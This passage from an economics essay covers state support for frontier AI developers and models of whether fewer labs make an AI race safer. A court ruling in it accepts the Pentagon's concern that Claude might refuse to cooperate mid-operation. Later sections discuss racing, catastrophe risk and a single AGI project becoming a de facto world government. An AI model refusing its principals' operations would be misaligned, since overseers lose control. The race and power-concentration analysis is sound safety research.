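Two economists who commented on the work raised doubts. Richard Harris noted that Boeing also had support, through military work. Catherine Mann pointed out that McDonnell Douglas might have built a competing aircraft if Airbus had not. In that case there would have been two firms either way, and the loans only affected whether the second was European or American.

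### Shipyards by the dozen

China made shipbuilding a strategic industry in 2006. Governments seldom disclose their subsidies to such industries, so Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, inferred them. Using records of orders and deliveries at shipyards in China, Japan and South Korea from 1998 to 2014, they estimated what costs would explain how much the yards built, how much they invested and when they entered or left the industry. Chinese yards' estimated costs dropped after the policy began, and the researchers attributed the drop to subsidies. They then simulated the industry without the subsidies.

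Chinese shipbuilders received an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, nearly half of the industry's revenue. With this support, 143 firms entered and 38 left, a net increase of 105. Without it, 64 would have entered and 43 would have left, a net increase of 21. The Chinese industry's HHI fell from 1,200 in 2004, equivalent to about eight firms of equal size, to less than 500, equivalent to more than 20. China's share of the world market grew by 42 percent, but 70 percent of the extra output replaced production at yards in Japan and South Korea.

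More than two-thirds of the money subsidized entry, for example through land at below-market prices. This attracted small, high-cost yards that would not otherwise have entered. Used alone, each yuan of entry subsidies would have added only 0.32 yuan to the industry's profits, compared with 0.50 for production subsidies and 0.74 for investment subsidies, which went mostly to efficient yards. The three together added just 0.18 yuan per yuan spent, because the production and investment subsidies kept the weak yards that the entry subsidies had attracted in business.

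Beijing stopped approving new shipyards in 2009, and from 2014 it gave priority to a "White List" of about 60 firms. Barwick and colleagues compared 56 of these with the 56 firms they expected to be most profitable, and only 31 were on both lists. The White List favoured state-owned yards. The number of active Chinese yards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020, partly because demand had collapsed after the financial crisis.

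Barwick and colleagues see the same proliferation of small firms in Chinese steel, cars and solar panels, and contrast it with South Korea, where a drive to build up heavy industry in the late 1970s helped a few conglomerates dominate. Part of the difference may be that Chinese provinces compete with one another, so a province has reason to want its own shipyard even when the country already has enough. Twelve provinces named shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006 to 2010, and sixteen did so for 2011 to 2015.

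Entry subsidies are much less able to increase the number of frontier AI developers because entry costs so much more. The subsidies for shipyards came to roughly $63 billion and brought in about 80 extra yards, or $0.8 billion per yard. Ignoring inflation, $63 billion would cover Anthropic's computing spending for about a year and a half at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

### A customer that wanted fewer suppliers

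In 1993, as military budgets shrank after the Cold War, US deputy defence secretary William Perry told the heads of the largest contractors that the Pentagon could not keep them all in business. The government also let merging companies charge part of their merger costs to their defence contracts. A Pentagon review in 2022 counted five large aerospace and defence contractors, down from 51, and three makers of tactical missiles, down from 13.

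Many of these companies would have merged or left the industry anyway, since the Pentagon, their main customer, was buying less. But the Pentagon could have tried to keep more of them in business by splitting its orders, and it chose to help them merge instead. By 1998 the government was worried enough to sue to block Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas during the same wave of mergers, so US as well as European policy contributed to the airliner duopoly.

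The Pentagon could do this because its contractors had few other customers for missiles and fighter aircraft. Frontier developers sell mostly to businesses and the public, so the government has much less power over them as a buyer.

### What Washington has paid and what it has only proposed

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their combined maximum of $800 million is about 3 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in during the third quarter of 2026. Because the contracts were the same size, they also gave no company an edge over the other three.

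The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The department signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including the same four developers. Access to the national laboratories' data and scientists could be valuable, but a collaboration agreement doesn't pay for a training run.

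The government has put far more into chips. In August 2025 it took about 10 percent of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had promised the company but not yet paid. Intel was losing money, but it was the only American company still trying to manufacture the most advanced processors, so the government could hardly let it fail. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum-computing companies about $2 billion in return for shares, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026).

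The plans for public stakes in AI developers would bring the companies no money, and no money or shares have changed hands yet. In *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, Deutscher (2026) values the stake that OpenAI has offered at $42.6 billion. The talks were still at an early stage in July, and the plan may need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 percent of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics.

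Some state support never appears as spending. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules and protection from competition. They class a bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 as covert because it would speed up data-centre construction and could leave utilities to cover the costs if the owners went bankrupt. They also cite the White House's request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, and looser federal rules on some data-centre debt.

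Their article is an opinion piece, and "bailout" is a strong word for a permitting law that the House had not yet voted on. But cheaper debt and faster construction would probably matter most to developers that rent computing power from companies that borrow to build it. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google, so such support may do more to keep independent developers in the market than the Pentagon's contracts have.

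### The government against Anthropic

A state can also weaken a developer. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

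According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings could stand because the courts were applying different laws. The California court read its law as requiring a bad motive on the supplier's part. The appeals court read the other law as requiring only that the Pentagon's concern be reasonable, and it accepted the concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation.

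Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 18, the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The government can also hurt a developer by stopping it from selling. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national, anywhere, use its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department withdrew the order on June 30, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for future models. Fable 5 was therefore off the market for nearly three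 weeks. The best model has typically kept first place for about seven weeks, so an order of this length can use up more than a third of a developer's time in the lead.

OpenAI also faced restrictions in the meantime, limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman said he had no objection to thorough safety testing but disliked having the government pick the customers.

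Anthropic suffered little visible damage from all this. It took in more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half of the year, and then made its record stock-market debut. It might have grown faster without the designation, but a company that sells mainly to private businesses can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller developer that depended on government work might not have survived. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour. They also warned that it would discourage developers from setting limits on how customers use their models.

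### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea has made the most explicit attempt to choose the number of developers. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a domestic model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). That August the science ministry picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It promised them chips, data and help with hiring, and planned to cut one team every six months (Asia Business Daily, *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*).

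The ministry did not keep to the plan after the first evaluation. In January 2026 it cut two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, amid a dispute over how much foreign technology some contestants had used. It then opened an extra round to fill the gap. Neither team wanted to return, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), and one person in the industry said that many companies saw too little reward for the risk. NC AI stayed in business, but losing public support pushed it away from general-purpose models, and it said it would concentrate on models for particular industries.

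A startup called Motif Technologies took the vacant place. By the next evaluation, in August, it had the best model, which scored 47 on an independent index of model performance, ahead of Upstage with 37, SK Telecom with 35 and LG with 31. The ministry eliminated Motif even though it ranked the startup's model first among all models from outside the United States and China.

The scoring rules explain how this could happen. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and users' ratings for 25. Yet the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks and 5 points apart in users' ratings. A large lead in capability could earn fewer points than a modest lead in popularity. Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that Motif objected and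 asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores. The ministry may have been right that the other models were more useful in practice. But if the aim was to approach the frontier, the ministry cut the contestant that had come closest, much as Beijing's White List missed many of the best shipyards.

The three remaining teams are competing for two final places, which the ministry will award in February 2027. The ministry promised them about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026. Even if each team received that many, and each chip was as powerful as three H100s, a team would have less than a five-hundredth of the computing power Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

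The ministry has since concluded that this is too little. It plans a separate frontier programme from March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, which participating companies will have to match. Most of the public money will go on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The ministry will choose one lead developer by tender (Reuters, *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*). Parliament has to approve the budget first, so this is still a proposal. If it goes ahead, South Korea will have gone in less than two years from backing five general-purpose developers to concentrating most of its money on one.

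The public share of the new programme would pay for about five weeks of Anthropic's computing at its recent rate. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University thinks the two programmes conflict, since users may prefer a successful frontier model to the winners of the original contest (The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026)).

The contest did get more companies to try building their own models. The deputy science minister, Ryu Je-myung, says that few Korean firms were doing so a year earlier, when chips were very scarce (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*). South Korea has therefore gained several developers, but none of its developers has reached the frontier so far.

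### Chinese cities and European champions

China's local governments support AI developers much as its provinces supported shipyards, but with smaller sums. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* notes that Beijing's city government has committed 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year to computing subsidies for companies that work with large models, and that Shenzhen, Shanghai and Chengdu have similar schemes. Moonshot takes in $14 million from customers in about five days. The subsidies could matter a good deal to a startup that adapts an existing model for hospitals or law firms, so they are more likely to increase the number of applications than the number of frontier developers.

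Direct investment has been larger. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu, now Z.ai. But Rhodium Group expects most state-led investment to keep going into chips, and the state's investment in DeepSeek was only a plan when Angela Huyue Zhang discussed it.

European governments have mostly backed one company, Mistral, which trails the frontier, and their support has so far helped to sustain it. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, owns shares in Mistral, but most of the company's funding is private. When Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The European Commission proposed in February 2025 to raise €20 billion for up to five very large public computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Many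 researchers and companies would share each centre, which would have a small fraction of OpenAI's computing power.

### Chip controls as support

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The government justifies the controls on security grounds, but they also help American developers by raising their rivals' costs. When chips are scarce, those that Nvidia cannot sell in China are available to other buyers. The government pays nothing for this help. The cost falls on Nvidia, which loses sales, and on Chinese developers.

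In a Tullock contest, a large enough rise in a rival's unit cost pushes it out. That has not happened to the leading Chinese developers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot entered after the US controls had begun. 01.AI and Baichuan have left the frontier race since then, but the cost of training and competition at home could explain their exits without the controls. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers more than they have reduced their number. Moonshot expects that its major releases would come half as often if it lost its overseas computing power, which fits this reading and suggests that tighter controls could still push developers out.

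The controls have also given the Chinese government a reason to pay for Chinese chips. If those chips become good enough, Chinese developers will have a supplier that the US government cannot cut off, and the controls will have helped American developers only temporarily.

### Who would have left without a state

No American frontier developer appears to owe its survival to public money. OpenAI and Anthropic raised more than $300 billion between them in 2026, so a $200 million government contract makes little difference to them. Google and Meta can fund their AI work from advertising. SpaceXAI has the closest connection to the state, but it is indirect. NASA helped save SpaceX from near bankruptcy in 2008 with a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the space station, and SpaceX now pays for Grok. But xAI reached the frontier on private money before SpaceX took it over.

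Most of the Chinese developers also had rich parent companies or private backers. Z.ai is the most likely to have needed state support, because city governments invested in it three times in a month when it had little revenue. But it also had wealthy private backers, so it might have found the money elsewhere.

The separation of the American and Chinese markets has probably kept more developers in business than any grant has. ChatGPT and Claude are not sold in mainland China, partly because regulators there must approve a chatbot before the public can use it and partly because the American companies refuse to sell there. Otherwise, the six Chinese developers would have to compete at home with two companies that earn far more. Alibaba and ByteDance could have afforded to continue, but at least one of the four smaller companies would probably have left the market by now.

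## Whether fewer firms would make the race safer

Some people would welcome the exit of a frontier developer. If AI could cause a catastrophe, and rivals neglect safety to keep up with each other, having fewer developers might be safer. Researchers have been modeling this idea since 2013, with differing results. In most of the models, extra developers raise the risk, but in one, the risk is highest with two developers and much lower with eleven.

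### A race in which caution costs speed

The first model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

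Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. Its AI also becomes 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. Teams cut safety until the two effects balance:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

With μ and *e* both at 1, the probability of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Reducing safety improves a team's chances of winning by the same amount in either case. But the expected harm to the team is smaller with five, because it will probably lose anyway, and only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

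More teams can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Weak teams then skimp most on safety, but they rarely win when there are many teams. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when capability matters little (μ = 1), but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent when capability matters a great deal (μ = 5).

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks if they all know each other's capabilities than if they know nothing, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Information in risky technology races* suggests instead that public knowledge of capabilities helps while the technology is still early and uncertain.

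The distance to the prize may matter more than the number of racers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many steps in which firms that ignore safety move faster but may suffer a disastrous setback. If ignoring safety makes a firm 1.5 times as fast and the prize is near, firms would do better if all were careful when the chance of a setback is above 33 percent, but careful behaviour spreads only when that chance is above 78 percent. When the prize is far away, firms earn more from steady progress and careful ones do well. Han and colleagues report that these results also hold with more racers.

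### Racing for something not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

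Their model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, firms keep racing even though success has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, whichever firm builds it. Every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the firm that builds AGI gains 50 if it is safe. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But a firm whose only rival refuses to stop loses 40 on average if it quits and 25 if it stays, since staying gives it an even chance of building AGI first.

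This could explain why some AI companies warn about the technology they are building. Just after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved safety well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

In this model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a catastrophe more likely only when the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With fewer firms, the extra resources let them improve both speed and safety. The same public grants could therefore reduce the danger in an industry of three labs and increase it in an industry of eleven. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also gives some support for a cautious public project, which could lead private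 rivals to take more care.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. The prospect of a larger catastrophe does not deter them, because the winner would gain decisive control. The paper proposes legal liability as a deterrent.

### What a month of delay is worth

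*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Labs that arrive earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future income.

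Delay gives safety researchers time to learn more before each new model, but it also keeps each existing model, which is dangerous too, in use for longer. Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*, and measures it as the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period.

How large does *V* have to be before a racing lab will accept a month's delay? With *N* equal labs, each creates 1/N of the danger, so one lab's delay lowers the total by V/N. The delay costs the lab *r*, the monthly discount rate, because later income is worth less. It also lowers the lab's chance of the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab therefore waits only if

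V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets *r* at 0.25 percent a month, so *Nr* is 0.75 percent with three labs. If the labs decided together, they would accept a month's delay whenever *V* was at least 0.25 percent. The 0.5-point difference comes from the hazard externality, the part of the risk from one lab's speed that falls on the others.

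The rest of the hurdle, κ(N − 1)π, comes from the contest between labs. κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. N − 1 is the number of rivals a lab can take the prize from, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, which is half with three labs. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent. Adding the other part of the hurdle brings the total to 8.3 percent, so three racing labs slow down only if *V* is at least that high. The hurdle would be 33 times lower if they decided together.

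| Labs | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability and chose κ to make the model produce that result. If the risk for three racing labs is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

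Labs in the main version also cannot go faster by cutting their safety research, which is the danger in the two earlier models. Gan does test a requirement that every lab use 25 percent of its computing power for safety. The three labs respond by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

The effect of the number of firms depends most on the assumption that each lab carries 1/N of the danger. Under this assumption, a fourth lab's entry makes the other three less dangerous at any given speed, which is hard to believe of real labs. Gan also considers the case in which each lab has its own fixed hazard. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Beyond three, each new lab makes the others slightly less eager to race, because a lab's expected winnings shrink relative to the rest of its business. Total risk still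 rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because more labs could cause the catastrophe.

A merger would also improve safety less than the table suggests. Each of Gan's labs has its own chips, so going from three labs to two removes a third of the industry's computing power. After a real merger, the remaining labs would have those chips and could use them to go faster.

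### Publication as a brake

Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would no longer reward speed. The hazard externality would also disappear. A lab that keeps its findings to itself gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but adds only 1/N of the danger. If it shares them, its research moves the common arrival date and the common danger by the same fraction, so it weighs the two as the whole industry would.

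This result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. If they wait three months, each lab has a three-month head start on its own findings, and some of the competition returns. Labs could also keep their best findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever the labs did publish. Gan leaves out the risk that foreign rivals or criminals would use the findings.

Still, the result challenges Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, which was that publication could speed up other developers. A lab that expected every new method to reach its rivals at once would have less reason to hurry to develop the next one, although publishing methods that already exist may speed up other developers.

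### Why two rivals can be more dangerous than eleven

Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists behind the AGI race model, had reached a very different conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In the paper's model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. Only the loosest restraints determine whether that happens, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals weakens its own technology without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up at the level of restraint set by the one that most wants to win.

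Let a catastrophe cost each developer 1 and winning be worth *w* to the most eager one. If α measures how strongly the contest favours the strongest technology, then in Polborn's numerical example the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1/(1 + N²(1 + w/N)/((N − 1)αw)).

With *w* at 0.1 and α at 30, the formula gives 42 percent for two developers, 39 percent for three, 35 percent for four and 20 percent for eleven. A developer with no rivals would stay at the level it knows to be safe.

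The risk falls as more developers compete because a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins. In a Tullock contest, each lab likewise spends less as rivals join, although total spending rises. As Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", so the harm a developer suffers in a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of rivals.

The result holds only if winning is worth no more to a developer than avoiding a catastrophe (*w* is at most 1). Polborn considers this condition mild because few people would accept an even chance of death for any prize. When *w* is between 1 and 5, the race is most dangerous with three developers.

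A more serious problem is that a newcomer may be more reckless than the developers already in the race. If two developers with *w* at 0.1 face a third with *w* at 0.2, the risk rises from 42 to 56 percent. In this model, having many developers is safer only if no newcomer wants to win much more than the others do.

### Rivals who hold back

Competition can also make firms wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms deciding when to release a model that might be unsafe. If a firm releases immediately, it finds out whether its model is safe and can withdraw it if not. A firm that waits can test its model privately, but the tests may miss a flaw. It can also learn from its rival's release, since the two models may have the same flaw. The firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if its rival follows.

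Suppose the market is worth 1 in each of two periods, an unsafe release costs 5, and there is a 25 percent chance that both models are unsafe. Private tests provide no information about their safety. A company that owned both models would expect to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.75 in the second, so it would release immediately. If the firms are separate and the first to release keeps 60 percent of the later market, it expects to gain only 0.45 in the second period, which does not cover the 0.5 loss. Neither firm releases first, because each would rather let the other take the risk.

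The same firms can also release too early. If a model has a 17 percent chance of having a flaw and tests catch every flaw, both firms would do slightly better by waiting, but each releases immediately to avoid being second. Choi and colleagues find that such a race is more likely when the firms' models are more alike.

In the first example, a merger would lead to an earlier and riskier release. But the model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and limit the damage. Nobody could learn from a rival's mistake if that mistake destroyed the whole industry.

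Firms might also agree to stop. When asked in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei agreed, but called an enforceable agreement "very hard". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask when two firms would stop without such an agreement.

In one model, each firm develops its technology until it decides to stop for good. Suppose another month of progress would raise a firm's profits by 2 percent but carries a 3 percent risk of ending the industry. In that case, a firm will stop if its rival has stopped. If each firm can see what the other does, either can stop first without fear of falling behind, because it knows the other will follow. The same is true for any number of firms, as long as each can see the others stop.

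If a firm learns of its rival's decision too late, both may keep racing until a disaster happens. The same can happen if each firm suspects that the other would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh study trust between only two firms, but trust would probably be harder to sustain among many. If one firm stops and each rival is 90 percent likely to follow, independently of the others, the race has a 90 percent chance of ending when there is one rival but only a 35 percent chance when there are ten.

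*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race if the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low and keep pace with safety research if the danger is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder when capabilities are hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Real labs sometimes withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

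This conflicts with the suicide region, where even enormous danger does not slow firms down. The difference comes largely from what the leader wins. If the leader gains permanent control, a firm that pauses may never get another chance. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm that falls behind still earns money, so it has something to protect.

### What the disagreement turns on

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Gan, and Polborn, each lab weighs the gain from taking more risk against the danger to itself. Their results differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how new labs affect that gain and danger.

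| Model | Gain from taking more risk, as labs are added | Added danger that a lab takes into account | Effect on each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, with no information | Stays the same | Shrinks | More reckless |
| Gan, main version | Hardly changes | Shrinks | Faster |
| Gan, with a fixed hazard for each lab | Hardly changes | Stays the same | Faster up to three labs, then slower |
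| Polborn | Shrinks | Hardly changes | More careful |

Which assumption about danger fits AI depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If only the winner's system could cause one, a lab with many rivals has less to fear from its own mistakes, as Armstrong and colleagues assume. If any lab's model could cause one, a lab with ten rivals is in as much danger from its own model as a lab with one rival, which fits Polborn's assumption and Gan's alternative version better.

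But if any lab could cause a catastrophe, more labs mean more chances of one. If each lab independently has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent with three labs and 20 percent with eleven. For eleven labs to be as safe as three, each would have to cut its own risk by nearly three-quarters. In Polborn's example, going from three developers to eleven cuts the risk by only about half. Extra labs add less danger if they tend to make the same mistakes. Most frontier models have the same basic design, so they probably share some flaws, but each lab can still make its own errors in security and testing.

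In both Gan's and Polborn's models, the risk depends at least as much on how decisive a lead is as on how many labs there are. In Gan's model with three labs, halving the decisiveness parameter κ lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing a lab does. In Polborn's example with two developers, reducing the corresponding parameter α from 30 to 3 lowers the risk from 42 to 7 percent. Leads in AI have been short so far, which suggests that a head start is not yet very decisive. If the intelligence feedback loop made leads last longer, the race could become more dangerous even with the same number of labs.

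### The case against a single project

A single developer has nobody to race, so in both models a monopoly is safer than any competition. But neither model accounts for what a monopolist might do with a powerful AI that works as intended.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate too much power. The research note, published by Forethought, responds to proposals for a government-led "Manhattan Project" for AI. A single project would end the race between Western labs and give spies fewer targets. But *AGI and World Government*, another Forethought note, suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved itself quickly enough. Several projects of similar strength could hold each other in check.

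A single Western project might not end the race. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* points out that teams within it could still compete. The effect on the race with China is also uncertain. A larger American lead could ease the pressure on the project to hurry, or could push China to go faster.

Relying on one model would also spread its flaws. Choi and colleagues warn that if banks, hospitals and government agencies all depend on the same model, one vulnerability could disrupt all of them at once. With several models in use, some would probably keep working.

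If a single project replaced competing labs, officials would lose a way to judge whether it was safe. Rivals have a reason to examine each other's systems and publicise their faults. A regulator can also ask why one lab spends less on testing than another, or why only one of them missed a dangerous ability. With a single project, the regulator could not make these comparisons, and it would find it hard to threaten to close the only domestic source of frontier models.

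As a compromise, a single, closely monitored organisation could train the most powerful models while competing companies adapted and sold them. This would end the domestic race to train them without giving one company all the customers, but only if outsiders could stop the organisation from using the models for its own purposes. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project run by several governments, which could spread control more widely but would require rival states to cooperate.

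### One rule for many firms

Governments could instead slow the labs without reducing their number. In Gan's model, a common rule lowers the risk to 6 percent however many labs there are, whereas merging until only two labs race still leaves a risk of 53 percent.

The rule that produces the 6 percent figure is extreme, though, because it nearly stops capability research and extends the period from a year and a half to almost six years. If the rule can delay progress by at most 12 months, the best version lowers the risk with three labs only to 47 percent, which is not much lower than the risk in a race between two.

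Voluntary restraint lowers the risk less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs in Gan's model adopts the rule on its own, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down in response to a credible commitment.

In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small act of restraint by one lab depends on the number of labs, N. Rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it. With two labs this multiple is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four it is 8, and with eleven it is 99. In a large field, one lab's caution is therefore likely to make the others speed up. This is a better argument for having few firms than the probabilities in Gan's table, because it does not depend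 on the assumed level of risk.

A promise by every lab to slow down would not hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment from September 2026, sets no limit on speed. An agreement between competitors could also break antitrust law, although Gan argues that officials can distinguish a limit on research from an agreement on prices.

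Enforcing a limit on the pace of development would require inspectors to check how each lab uses its chips, since a lab that secretly sped up would still gain an advantage. Inspectors could do this more easily at three American labs than at eleven labs in the United States and China. An American rule also would not bind the Chinese labs. The number of firms may therefore matter more for enforcing a limit than for how hard they race without one.

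## How safety investment divides among the remaining firms

However many developers remain, each has to decide how much to spend on safety and may hope that another will spend the money instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, points out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society at large. Its rivals also benefit, since a catastrophe could ruin the whole industry. How much each firm spends depends largely on how the firms' efforts combine to reduce risk.

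### Total effort and the weakest effort

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which people's efforts can combine to produce a shared good. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates them with a walled city. The city's safety depends on total effort if the wall's strength reflects all the work put into it, on the weakest effort if attackers climb over at the lowest point, and on the best effort if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

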